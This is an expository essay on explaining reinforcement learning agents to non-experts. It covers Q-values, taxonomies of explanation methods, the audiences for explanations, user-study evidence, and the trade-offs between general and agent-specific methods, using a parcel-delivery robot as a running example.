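# Explaining reinforcement learning agents to non-experts: general methods and methods built for one agent or task

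## Reinforcement learning agents and the kinds of explanation given for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it comes to favour actions that bring more reward. Researchers have trained agents to play Go and video games, steer robots, control traffic lights and plan medical treatment. Such an agent follows rules that nobody wrote down, and with most modern agents people cannot simply read those rules off after training. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to find reasons for an agent's behaviour that people can understand. Most of its methods so far serve developers and other specialists, although people who live or work alongside an agent also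 have questions about it.

Suppose a robot is delivering a parcel in an apartment building and can reach the flat by a short corridor or a long one. The short corridor is wet because a cleaner has just mopped it, and the long one is dry. The robot takes the long corridor, and the resident waiting for her parcel asks why.

### States, rewards and Q-values

The *environment* is everything the robot acts on, including corridors, doors, puddles and passers-by, and the rules by which one situation leads to the next. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here consists of the robot's position, its battery charge, the parcel's address and whether the floor ahead is wet. The robot's *actions* at the fork are to enter the short corridor or the long one. The designers set the *rewards*, which are a gain for each delivery, a small loss for every second on the way and a large loss for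 slipping. The *policy* is the rule the robot has learned for choosing an action in each state.

A robot can base its actions only on its sensor readings, which may miss part of the state. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a camera image of a door, which could come from many different places, each requiring a different action. An explanation of a robot's action that cites a puddle its sensors never registered is false, even if it sounds sensible.

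The agent learns to maximise the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, applied once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting alone favours short routes. The robot therefore has two reasons to take the wet corridor, the discount and the loss per second, and one reason to avoid it, the danger of slipping.

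The *Q-value* of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning, a common training algorithm, builds these estimates up from experience. After each step the agent takes the reward r it has just received, adds the discounted Q-value of the best action a′ in the new state s′, and moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that sum:

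Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The correct answer to the resident's question is therefore that the long corridor had the higher Q-value. This answer is useless to her because the Q-value combines the parcel, the delay and the risk of a fall into one number, and she wanted to know which of them decided the choice. Some agents don't have even that number, because one family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly and need not estimate Q-values.

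### Why nobody can read the policy

In a small enough environment, the policy can be a table with one row per state, and anyone could look up the row for the fork. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) explains that a table needs separate, countable states, so someone must divide continuous quantities such as speed into levels. Finer levels make the policy more accurate but the table much larger. Six sensor readings with a hundred levels each give a trillion rows. A neural network instead computes the action, or the Q-values, from the state through layers of weighted sums and simple functions. It often gives sensible outputs for states that never came up in training.

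The rule is now stored in the weights of those sums, which may number in the millions. Deproost and colleagues give two reasons why looking at the weights helps so little. A weight affects the output only in combination with the weights of all the other layers, so it means nothing on its own. Two networks with quite different weights can also behave in much the same way, so it is no use searching for the one weight that stands for "avoid wet floors".

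*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) goes further and calls it impossible to understand such a policy or prove properties of it. That claim is too strong, because Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how one network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed in a particular direction, so the channels together hold a planned route. When the researchers erased what the 59 route channels had carried over from the previous step, the rate of solved puzzles fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37. The researchers could not label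 21 of the 96 channels, and labelling the rest took specialists with full access to the network. A non-expert would find the network as opaque as before unless somebody turned these findings into an explanation.

### The standard classification

The usual classification of explanations comes from explainable AI in general. Puiutta and Veith (2020) applied it to reinforcement learning in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, and *TREX* (2026) still presents two of the classification's three distinctions as the common ones.

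Explanations differ in scope. A *local* explanation accounts for a single decision, while a *global* explanation accounts for the whole policy. For example, "The short corridor was wet" is a local explanation, and "It avoids wet floors unless the detour is very long" is a global one. The global explanation would help the resident guess what the robot will do tomorrow.

Explanations also differ in timing. An *intrinsic* explanation comes from an agent whose designers kept the policy simple enough to read, for example as a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in actions. A *post-hoc* explanation is produced after training, often with a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the agent. Puiutta and Veith see a trade-off. A readable policy provides an accurate explanation but tends to perform worse, while post-hoc methods don't affect performance but make a simple,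 satisfying explanation harder to get. They found post-hoc methods much more common, apparently because simplifying a complex agent is easier than building a simple one that works.

Methods also differ in what they require of the agent. A *model-specific* method needs a particular architecture, learning algorithm or training procedure. A *model-agnostic* method can handle any policy, typically because it uses only the agent's inputs and outputs. According to Puiutta and Veith, this distinction usually corresponds to timing, since intrinsic methods are model-specific and post-hoc methods are mostly model-agnostic.

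*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes two post-hoc ways of making a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input that most affect the agent's choice. One blurs or removes part of the image and checks whether the decision changes, so anyone who can run the agent can use it. The other uses the network's internal weights to calculate how strongly each part of the image influences the output, so it works only on neural networks and only for someone with access to those weights.

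The surveys also differ on where some methods belong. PIRL trains a neural network and then searches for a short, readable program that behaves like it. Puiutta and Veith list it as intrinsic, presumably because the program ends up as the policy, while Gajcin and Dusparic list it as post-hoc. Reward decomposition, which splits the reward into named parts such as speed and safety, appears as post-hoc in the 2020 survey, but Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the designer makes the split before the agent starts learning. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on a taxonomy. He sorts methods first by whether they explain the policy, one action, or a particular sequence of interactions, and the last of these doesn't clearly fit as either local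 or global. The labels are still useful, but it is safer to ask whether a given method needs the network's weights, its Q-values, some control over training, or only the chance to watch the agent at work.

### Model-agnostic and model-free

The word "model" is confusing because it has two meanings. In "model-agnostic" it means the trained system that someone wants to explain. In reinforcement learning, as Milani and colleagues explain, it means the environment's rules, which are the probabilities of moving from one state to another and the rewards that come with each step. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) uses this second meaning to define the two main styles of learning. A *model-free* method learns how to act without learning the rules, while a *model-based* method learns the rules and derives its behaviour from them. The delivery robot would be model-free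 if training had only lowered the Q-value of wet corridors, and model-based if it had learned how often wet floors lead to slips and used that to work out its route.

"Model-free" therefore describes how an agent learns, and "model-agnostic" describes which agents an explanation method can handle. Any combination can occur. The blurring test works just as well on a model-based agent. The Sokoban network is model-free, but Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation of it is highly model-specific because it depends on the channels of one architecture.

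The same network shows that an agent trained with a model-free method can still learn to plan and can learn part of a model of its environment. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this architecture too and found that it forms plans internally, and that altering those plans changes what the agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues then found weights that encode how each move changes positions on the board, which is part of a model of the environment.

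Even within explainability research, the meaning of "model-agnostic" varies. Deproost and colleagues use the term for their own method, and at one point they seem to mean that the method can use any kind of simple surrogate.

### What a sequence of decisions adds

Explaining an agent partly resembles explaining a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "accept" and "reject". Gajcin and Dusparic observe that in both cases a black box takes in a set of features and puts out one answer, which is why researchers could adapt saliency maps from classifiers with little change. Such tools show the resident which features mattered at that moment, for example that the wet-floor reading did and the battery charge did not. They do not show how the decision relates to the others in its series.

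Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the gap with a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. A user asks why the agent moved right. A good answer may cite a past event (it picked up the blue key earlier), a future goal (it is heading for the blue lock) or a preference between goals. The fastest route crosses ice, which carries a small chance of a large penalty, and this agent puts speed before safety. The past can affect a decision only through what the agent's present state still records, such as the key it is carrying, but a person who asks why often needs to know how the agent got the key. The delivery robot puts safety before speed, but the resident cannot tell this from what is visible in the corridor.

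An action's consequences can also arrive late. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore called temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result, the biggest problem facing a reinforcement learning agent. Anyone explaining the agent faces the same problem. If the robot slips, it does so ten metres past the fork where it chose its corridor. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) addresses this by explaining an action through a forecast. For each future step, up to a chosen horizon, the method gives the expected value of some outcome if the agent takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards. For the robot, this would produce a timeline for each corridor, showing the chance of a slip and the chance of a completed delivery at each step, whereas the Q-value combines them into a single number.

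A prediction of an agent's outcomes may not explain its decisions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes between an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. Its example is an agent that follows signs showing a direction and a distance. The agent uses only the directions to decide where to turn, but an observer can use the distances to predict its return. An explanation based on the distances would account for the prediction but misstate why the agent turned left.

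Finally, an agent's actions partly determine which states it meets next. The robot's choice of corridor determines where it will be and what its sensors will detect for the next minute, whereas a classifier's decision on one loan application has no effect on which applicant comes next. Some reinforcement learning problems also lack this effect, such as the contextual bandits that Murphy describes. There, a system might pick an advertisement for each web page and earn a reward for a click, without influencing which page comes next. An explanation of the kind used for classifiers leaves out little in these problems.

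Gajcin and Dusparic note that several explanation methods for classifiers rely on a training set, and that a reinforcement learning agent has no natural equivalent. There is only a record of the states the agent has visited, which depends on the agent's own policy. A robot that always turns into the dry corridor produces hardly any data about the wet one. Milani and colleagues similarly warn that surrogate models learn only from the states and actions in the agent's example runs and may fail in new situations. If the resident asks what the robot would have done with both corridors wet, the recordings may not contain the answer.

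## Deciding who the explanation is for

The same explanation can help one person and be worthless to another, so its designer has to decide early who it is for. The Q-values that meant nothing to the resident would be useful to the engineer who trained the delivery robot. If the values of the two corridors were almost equal, he would suspect that a slightly smaller penalty for slipping would send the robot through the puddle. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose engineer and passenger may need quite different explanations. They argue that the question "explainable to whom?" is implicit in the whole field, but that the people involved are often overlooked in technical debates.

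### Five audiences

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish five audiences. Applied to the robot, their scheme looks like this:

| Audience | In the robot's case | What they want to do with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The engineer who trained it | Improve the robot and add new functions |
| Domain experts | The manager who runs deliveries in the building | Decide whether to trust the robot, and learn from it |
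| Affected users | The resident | Understand her own situation and check that the decision was fair |
| Executives | The head of the delivery company | Check that the company follows the rules, and understand how it uses AI |
| Regulators | A safety inspector | Audit the robot and certify that it complies with the law |

A property that matters to one audience may not matter to another. Heuillet and colleagues give the example of transferability, which is whether a model trained for one task can be used for others. A transferable model saves developers training time, but users may never know that it is transferable.

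The audiences also need their explanations at different times. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, divide work on an agent into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. Specialists in reinforcement learning need explanations in the first three phases, and domain experts need them during learning and evaluation. End-users need them only during deployment. During development, the engineer wants to compare versions of the agent, and he wants quick explanations for a first look and exhaustive ones for a close inspection. The resident needs a fast, clear and short explanation that doesn't interrupt her. Retzlaff and colleagues also recommend that a deployed agent communicate what it intends to do and how uncertain it is. For the robot, that could be a message that it is taking a longer route and will probably be two minutes late.

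Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected good evidence of what else she might ask. They showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work, had them write questions for the robot, and sorted the 1,893 questions into 12 categories. The largest category, at 21.4%, was questions about details of the task, such as which ingredients went into a salad. Questions about the robot's abilities made up 12.6%, and questions about how well the task had gone made up 10.7%. Why-questions, which get most of the attention in explainable robotics, made up 9.8%, and questions about technical details 2.7%. The participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each question. They gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would handle difficult situations and how it made sure it was acting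 correctly. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating.

The 9.8% probably understates the demand for reasons. Questions about how the robot knew something (6.4%) or how it decided (5.4%) are also requests for reasons in a broad sense, and together the three categories make up more than a fifth of the total. But Wachowiak and colleagues had told participants to ask questions that would make the robot explain itself, which should have increased the number of why-questions. The participants were also judging from clips that averaged 35 seconds, and they had no personal stake in what the robot did, such as a parcel they were waiting for.

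Self-described novices in robotics asked more often about plain facts, such as what the robot had done or the state of the room. More experienced people asked more about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions. The resident may well want to know where her parcel is before she asks about corridors, while her engineer can look up the parcel's location in the logs.

### Whom the published methods serve

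Heuillet and colleagues list 15 methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents and name the audience for each. They name experts for 14 of the methods, users for five, developers for three, executives for two and regulators for none. Nine methods are for experts alone. One method, which compiles video highlights of an agent playing an arcade game, is for users alone.

The count may overstate how well the field serves domain experts. The scheme uses "experts" to mean doctors, insurance agents and others who know the task, but one of the nine methods labeled as for experts alone displays a network's attention weights, which are numbers for how strongly the network relates one object in a picture to another. It is hard to see what an insurance agent would do with those. Heuillet and colleagues say in their discussion that several promising approaches, including this one, mostly target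 technical domain experts and researchers.

Puiutta and Veith set a stricter test by asking whether anyone had tried the method on non-experts. They counted five such methods out of thirteen, although their table has fifteen entries. Only three of the five gave contrastive explanations, which answer "why this and not that?". The two surveys are not independent evidence, since three of these five methods are also among the five that Heuillet and colleagues consider suitable for users. Both date from 2020 and cover only a few papers.

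Saulières, whose much larger survey covers papers up to 2024, says only that a relatively small proportion of the works include a user study. He ends with four needs of the field, two of which concern users directly. He thinks researchers should evaluate every method with at least one user study, whether its eventual users are domain experts, developers or lay people, and should supply a user interface with each method, which he considers as important as the method itself. The other two needs are comparisons between methods and better metrics. The user studies that do exist often collect only opinions. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) found that few papers, though a growing number, ask users questions with right and wrong answers.

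### Why specialists come first

Debugging is an obvious reason. An agent's behaviour depends on the reward function, the observations, the network and the training algorithm, and any of them can be faulty. Heuillet and colleagues give debugging as one of the two main arguments for explaining agents. The other is that society will not fully accept agents in fields such as medicine and finance unless they can justify their decisions to people. Debugging doesn't seem to be the only reason, though, because developers appear in only three of the 15 rows of their table. It may matter just as much that most of the agents in these papers play games or control robots in laboratories. These agents are never deployed, so researchers are the only people who need explanations from them.

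Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argue that most AI researchers build explanations for themselves instead of for users. They borrow the phrase "the inmates are running the asylum" from Alan Cooper's book on software design, where he makes the same criticism of programmers. Their evidence is weak, as it comes from what they call a light scan of the literature. A better test is to compare the explanations that researchers favour with those the public prefers.

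Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, ran such a test with explanations of online advertisements and loan decisions. The respondents, 216 in one study and 960 in another, chose between a ranking of the factors behind the decision and a counterfactual explanation, which tells people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Researchers' fondness for counterfactuals was a poor guide to what these respondents preferred. For advertisements, they preferred a simple ranking of the factors that had counted in favour of the decision, and for approved loans they preferred rankings in general. For refused loans, neither format was clearly preferred.

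Explanations designed by specialists can please beginners. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, gave ten novices and ten machine-learning experts the same three standard explanations of a classifier. The novices were more satisfied than the experts, who wanted more detail and completeness, but with only 20 people the difference was marginal (p = 0.082). Satisfaction alone doesn't show that explanations serve lay people well, because people are bad at judging what they have understood. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, had 149 people rate their understanding of a classifier and then tested them on it. The ratings had almost no correlation with the test scores (0.014).

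Many methods also give their results in the agent's own variables. Puiutta and Veith reproduce one such result for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an agent has to get a car up a hill. The car's velocity has an influence of 376.86 and its position an influence of 171.28. A specialist can see that velocity matters about twice as much, but a lay person can't tell what the numbers measure or whether they are large. Researchers can remove this obstacle. Ehsan and Riedl collected more than 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 people playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and trained a network to produce similar sentences for an agent's moves. Researchers have little reason to do that much extra work if they expect only other researchers to read the result.

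Cost is the least convincing reason to avoid studies with lay people, because the sums are small for a research project. Nimmo and colleagues paid each participant £4.50 for about half an hour, or roughly £670 altogether. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which tested a tool for explaining plans, 131 people each received £4.20 and a bonus of up to £5, so the total was between £550 and £1,200. Heuillet and colleagues point out that lay people are also easier and cheaper to recruit than domain experts, so a tight budget is a reason to test on lay people first. Researchers who test a method only by computer do avoid larger difficulties. A study with people takes time, and it requires skills that an engineer may not have. Nimmo and colleagues had to build a website with a practice task and attention checks, and obtain ethical approval. Even a finished survey can go wrong.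 Several participants in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* reported that the task or the explanations had confused them.

### What people ask of an explanation

Psychologists and philosophers have studied how people explain things to each other. *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023) summarises the main results of Miller's survey of this work. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, pick out one or two of the many contributing causes, and treat explaining as a social exchange, so the content depends on who is talking to whom.

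Someone who asks why a thing happened usually means why it happened instead of something else. Puiutta and Veith add that explaining an event completely takes more mental effort than explaining the difference between two options. But people tend to leave the alternative out. Only 28% of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected stated one. Otherwise, whoever answers has to guess it, and a wrong guess can lead to an answer that is true but doesn't address the question. When the resident asks "Why did you take the long corridor?", she probably means "and not the short one", but she might also mean "instead of waiting until the floor was dry".

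People can like contrasts without liking counterfactuals, as the respondents in Ramon and colleagues' studies showed. The researchers had predicted that counterfactuals would do better after bad news, because people prefer to think about how something good could come about. After a refusal, a counterfactual describes how the applicant could have got the loan, while after an approval it describes how she could have lost it. A late parcel is more like a refusal, so "it would have taken the short corridor if the floor had been dry" should suit the resident well enough. However, this extrapolates from loans to parcel deliveries, and the respondents were choosing on behalf of fictional customers.

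The advice to name only one or two causes also needs qualifying. In all but one of the situations that Ramon and colleagues tested, respondents preferred explanations with six factors to those with three. Perhaps people want more of the evidence when a company's algorithm has made a decision about them than when a friend explains why he was late. However, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) mentions a study in which people who received a lot of information performed no better at their task than people who received little. Even six factors are only a selection from the dozens of readings that a robot's sensors produce.

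People also explain behaviour by what someone was trying to do, and they do the same with machines. About 6% of the questions in Wachowiak and colleagues' collection concerned the robot's mental state, including what it thought its task was and whether it had enjoyed it. Participants in Ehsan and Riedl's studies valued explanations that conveyed the Frogger agent's motivations and showed some foresight, for example that it had moved right to gain time to react to cars. "It tries to avoid falls" can be a fair summary of a policy trained with a large penalty for slipping.

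A designer who goes only by what people like can end up with explanations that are made up. Ehsan and Riedl built two versions of their explanation generator, one that received only the part of the screen the agent took into account and one that received the whole screen. Participants generally preferred the more detailed explanations, which the whole-screen version was designed to produce. Those explanations could cite things the agent had never registered, such as a truck. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that their method gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision-making in exchange for speed.

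An explanation is more useful if the person can act on it. For classifiers, research on algorithmic recourse aims to tell people, such as refused loan applicants, what they could do to get a different decision. Saulières finds that several methods for reinforcement learning agents come close to this because they generate counterfactual states, but that they give no recommendations. The only work he identifies as drawing directly on recourse looks for a counterfactual state that the agent could reach through its own actions. Without such a restriction, a method might tell the resident that the robot would have been quicker if the building had a third corridor, which she cannot add. It would be more useful to tell her that the robot would have been quicker on a dry floor, because she can ask the cleaner to mop at another time.

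Sometimes the person uses the explanation to correct the agent. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment in which people improved a robot arm's behaviour by demonstrating the task. A person who only watches the arm has to work out alone what is wrong with it. The explanation names what the arm has not learned to take into account, such as a nearby person or a laptop on the table, so that the demonstration can concentrate on that. The experiment tested whether this makes correcting the arm less mentally demanding. The explanation always named the right feature, so the results measure the effect of a perfect explanation, whereas a real one will sometimes lead people to correct the wrong problem.

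### Tailoring to groups or to individuals

Puiutta and Veith want explanations that adapt to the user's experience, education, culture and knowledge of the task. Reasonable evidence supports this for broad groups. Novices and experienced people asked household robots different questions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a study in which machine-learning experts focused on the system's intermediate outputs, while the other participants prioritized surrogates of the whole system.

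Nimmo and colleagues doubt that it is worth going further and tailoring explanations to individuals. Their 149 participants spent 20 minutes checking online comments that a classifier had labelled as toxic or harmless. For each comment, the screen highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the label. The researchers recorded each person's age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits, and compared these with how much the person used the system, trusted it, claimed to understand it and actually understood it. Only age and openness to new ideas were reliably linked to actual understanding, both negatively. A person thirty years older scored about two points lower out of 15. Nimmo and colleagues suspect that their short questionnaire measured openness badly. Age and the five traits together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores. They conclude that lay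 users may be more alike than different, and that designers should first learn to serve larger groups such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators.

This is weaker evidence against tailoring than it seems. All participants saw the same kind of explanation, so the study shows that most personal characteristics did not predict how well people coped with that kind, but not whether the older participants would have done better with another. It also shows little about how lay people and specialists differ, because almost all participants rated their experience with AI between 1 and 4 on a scale that went up to 10.

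Ramon and colleagues did vary the explanations, and they found a link with cognitive style. They gave respondents a short test of whether people think past the first answer that comes to mind. In explanations of loan decisions, high scorers preferred specific details over general categories more strongly than low scorers did, but low scorers also tended to prefer specific details. In the first study, the average preference for specific details was 0.34 on a scale where zero means no preference, and it was still about 0.14 for people who scored one standard deviation below average on the test. On these figures, a designer who knew an applicant's score would usually have picked the same version. The type of decision made more difference, since respondents preferred general categories for advertisements, where their test scores had no clear effect.

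Tailoring explanations to a person also requires collecting data about them. Nimmo and colleagues think that a long questionnaire could be worthwhile only for a system that people use regularly, and they know of very few such systems that offer explanations to lay users. The resident is unlikely to fill in a personality test to find out why her parcel is late. Letting her ask follow-up questions would be simpler. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* supports this approach, citing a study in which non-experts were unhappy with fixed explanations and wanted to get them through conversation. The resident could stop at "the floor was wet" or keep asking, and the robot's designers would not need to know anything about her personality.

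## Choosing between a general method and one built for the agent

To answer the resident's questions, the delivery company could use an existing method that works on any agent or pay someone to build one for this robot. Few methods are completely general or completely specific to one agent, however. A method can depend on the agent's architecture, the learning algorithm, the environment, or access, such as permission to read the network's weights. A method that doesn't depend on one of these may still depend on the others, and "model-agnostic" means only that it doesn't depend on the architecture or algorithm.

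### Four kinds of dependence

Grad-CAM, a saliency-map method that uses a network's internals, depends on the network's architecture. It needs a neural network that processes images, but the network can be trained with any algorithm.

With SARFA, another way of making saliency maps, it is the algorithm that matters. As Saulières describes it, SARFA alters part of the picture, which turns the state s into s′, and compares the Q-values before and after. The altered part is important for the chosen action a if the drop

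Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

is much larger than the drop for any other action. An alteration that lowers all the Q-values equally doesn't count. Any architecture can supply the Q-values, but some algorithms never estimate them.

An action influence model answers why-questions from a diagram of causes and effects in the agent's environment. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, having more supply depots helps the agent destroy more enemy units. Heuillet and colleagues list this method with five learning algorithms, more than any other in their table, but someone has to draw a new diagram for each game. The original method also fits equations to the diagram while the agent trains, so it doesn't help someone who receives a finished agent.

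RACCER can explain any policy, but it needs a running environment in which to try out sequences of actions. It uses them to find counterfactual states, which are slightly changed situations in which the agent would act differently. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) call RACCER and the other methods in their software library "completely model-agnostic", but they had to modify a simulated bike-sharing system before the library could explain that system's agent.

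*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) presents a method that needs no access to the policy beyond showing it a state and seeing which action it chooses. Elashkin and Grumberg used it on one agent trained with a form of Q-learning and on another whose algorithm adjusts the policy directly. But the method works only if the policy always takes the same action in the same state and the environment's states split into separate, countable variables. A person has to choose those variables, and the choice can change the explanation.

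STACHE looks for the smallest change that would alter the agent's action. Each step in a number counts as one unit, as does each change of category. Suppose the robot, with its battery at 80%, would have taken the short corridor if the floor had been dry or if the battery had been at 60%. If the designer records the charge in percent, the battery change counts as 20 units and the floor change as one, so the explanation names only the wet floor. If he records it as high, medium or low, each change counts as one unit and the explanation names both, even though the robot's policy is the same.

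### What each kind of access allows

The company can't always choose how much access it has to the agent. The supplier may keep the weights secret, or the company may have only a log of past deliveries. The table is ordered from the least access to the most. The policy graph in the first row uses predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a state, such as "the floor is wet".

| Access | What it helps to explain | Example | Described by |
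|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | What the agent usually does in a certain kind of situation, and what tends to follow | Policy graph, which groups recorded states by predicates and links them by actions | Saulières |
| Queries to the policy | Which changes to the situation would change the action | STACHE | Elashkin and Grumberg |
| Q-values | How close the decision was, and which features affected one action in particular | SARFA | Saulières |
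| A simulator that can be reset | What would have followed from a different action | RACCER | Gajcin and colleagues |
| Network internals | Which parts of the input the network used, and sometimes what it planned | Grad-CAM | Saulières |
| The training run | Which kind of reward an action serves, and what the agent expects to happen | Reward decomposition | Heuillet and colleagues |

The order is only rough. A safety inspector might have a simulator of the building and never see a Q-value.

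More access can also improve the answer to the same question. GANterfactual-RL, another method in Gajcin and colleagues' library, produces counterfactual states from recordings alone. It trains a network to turn a state in which the agent took one action into a similar state in which it would take another. However, it doesn't account for the order of events or the role of chance, so it may produce a state that the robot could never reach. RACCER produces only reachable states, and gives priority to those that take few actions to reach and depend little on chance.

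A simulator also makes experiments possible. The method in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) randomly changes an agent's actions and measures the effect on total reward. It then condenses the results into a small causal model of the behaviour that matters most for success or failure. Doing this with the real robot would be dangerous, because it would swerve at random in corridors full of people.

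Some explanations need information that the agent must learn during training. A belief map, for example, shows which states the agent expects to reach after an action, and the agent has to learn it alongside its Q-values. The map can't be recovered from the Q-values afterwards, because different sequences of states can have the same expected reward.

### The case for general methods

Heuillet and colleagues complained in 2020 that most of the methods they had reviewed were designed for one task, often a game or a robotics exercise, and were hard to extend to real applications. Many methods assume particular properties of the environment. Agents are also built differently, and some contain more than one model. An actor-critic agent, for example, has one part that picks the actions and another that estimates how good each situation is. Heuillet and colleagues wanted more approaches that don't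 focus on one task or algorithm. Explainable AI already had general tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output.

Their complaint is fair, but a method that researchers tried on only one task may still work on others. Their table lists the blurring test for saliency maps with a single algorithm and a few Atari games. Saulières later found three works that build on the test, including one that modified it for a grid world. The 2020 table lists reward decomposition with a grid game and a landing exercise. Researchers have since used it for a robot that works with people and adapted it to explain a parcel drone's actions by the risks the drone was avoiding. Both times, someone had to decide again which kinds of reward or risk to distinguish. A method is strictly *environment-independent* only if people can move it to another task without rebuilding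 any of it by hand, so reward decomposition doesn't qualify.

Researchers have partly met the demand for general tools by borrowing LIME and SHAP. The 2025 version of Saulières's survey counts 15 works that use such general-purpose methods to show which features affected a decision, compared with 32 on saliency maps, which need an image as input. General methods are more common than the count of 15 suggests, since the blurring test also works on any agent that takes images. For whole policies, the survey lists 34 works that train a surrogate and 54 that make the policy readable from the start, so general methods are a sizable minority.

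General methods also have practical advantages. A method that only queries the policy works on a closed agent, even after the supplier retrains it. The researchers who labelled the Sokoban network's channels might have to start again if the network were retrained, because the new version could store the same plans in other channels.

Elashkin and Grumberg measured the *robustness region* of an agent's decisions at three stages of training in Taxi, a small exercise in which a taxi fetches a passenger and takes her to a destination. A decision's robustness region is the connected set of similar states in which the agent does the same thing. In a state where the taxi should have driven south towards the passenger, the half-trained agent drove north, and the region contained only that one state, so any small change altered the decision. The fully trained agent drove south, and the region had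 grown to 125 states. For the decision to pick up the passenger, both versions had a region of three states. A small region is appropriate here because the taxi should try to pick up a passenger in only a few situations. The robot's engineer could run the same comparison after every update.

General methods also make it easier to compare agents from different suppliers. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, point out that existing methods produce results with little in common. A saliency map marks pixels, HIGHLIGHTS returns video clips of an agent's most important moments, and VIPER turns the policy into a decision tree. If one supplier offered video clips and another a decision tree, the company would struggle to tell which robot was safer.

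Another reason for a safety inspector to prefer a general method is that he can apply it himself. If the supplier has built the explanations into the robot, the inspector has to trust the supplier he is inspecting to explain it accurately.

### The case against general methods

An agent's behaviour is often consistent with more than one goal. Two robots might both avoid wet floors, one because its designers penalised slipping and the other because its designers penalised wheel marks. They might choose the same corridor in every state that anyone tests. A resident who hears that her robot "avoids wet floors" has a true explanation, but she can't tell from it what the robot will do on a dry, highly polished floor. A test on such a floor could distinguish the two goals if the robot's sensors register polish and somebody thinks to run the test.

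Rachum and colleagues plan to break agents deliberately and see which explanation methods help to repair them. Several of their proposed faults would be hard to tell apart by watching the agent. In one small grid, a large treasure is worth 10 points and a small one is worth 1. An agent may settle for small treasures because its training capped all rewards at the same level, because its discount factor was 0.3 instead of 0.99, or because someone had set the large treasure's reward to 1.5. Recordings of the three agents would look much the same. Asking what each agent would do if both treasures were equally close would help somewhat. The agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer the large treasure, while the other two should both take it, so telling those two apart would need more tests.

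Access to the training run doesn't fully solve this problem. Rachum and colleagues also mention goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers never intended. A robot whose reward has a part called "safety" may have learned to avoid shiny floors instead. An explanation based on safety would then mislead the resident, and a few queries about shiny but dry floors would reveal the mistake. A built-in explanation is therefore worth checking with a general method.

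General methods also use less information about the agent. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023) stresses that a deep reinforcement learning agent may contain several models that work together, whereas queries show only the resulting action. Vouros thinks operators need to understand an agent's objectives, abilities and preferences, because they have to judge when to trust it and when to take over. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) calls for explanations that take account of attitudes to risk and of the limits on what the decision-maker can compute. The engineer can look up the robot's penalty for slipping, while an outsider could estimate its attitude to risk by lengthening the detour until the robot chose the puddle.

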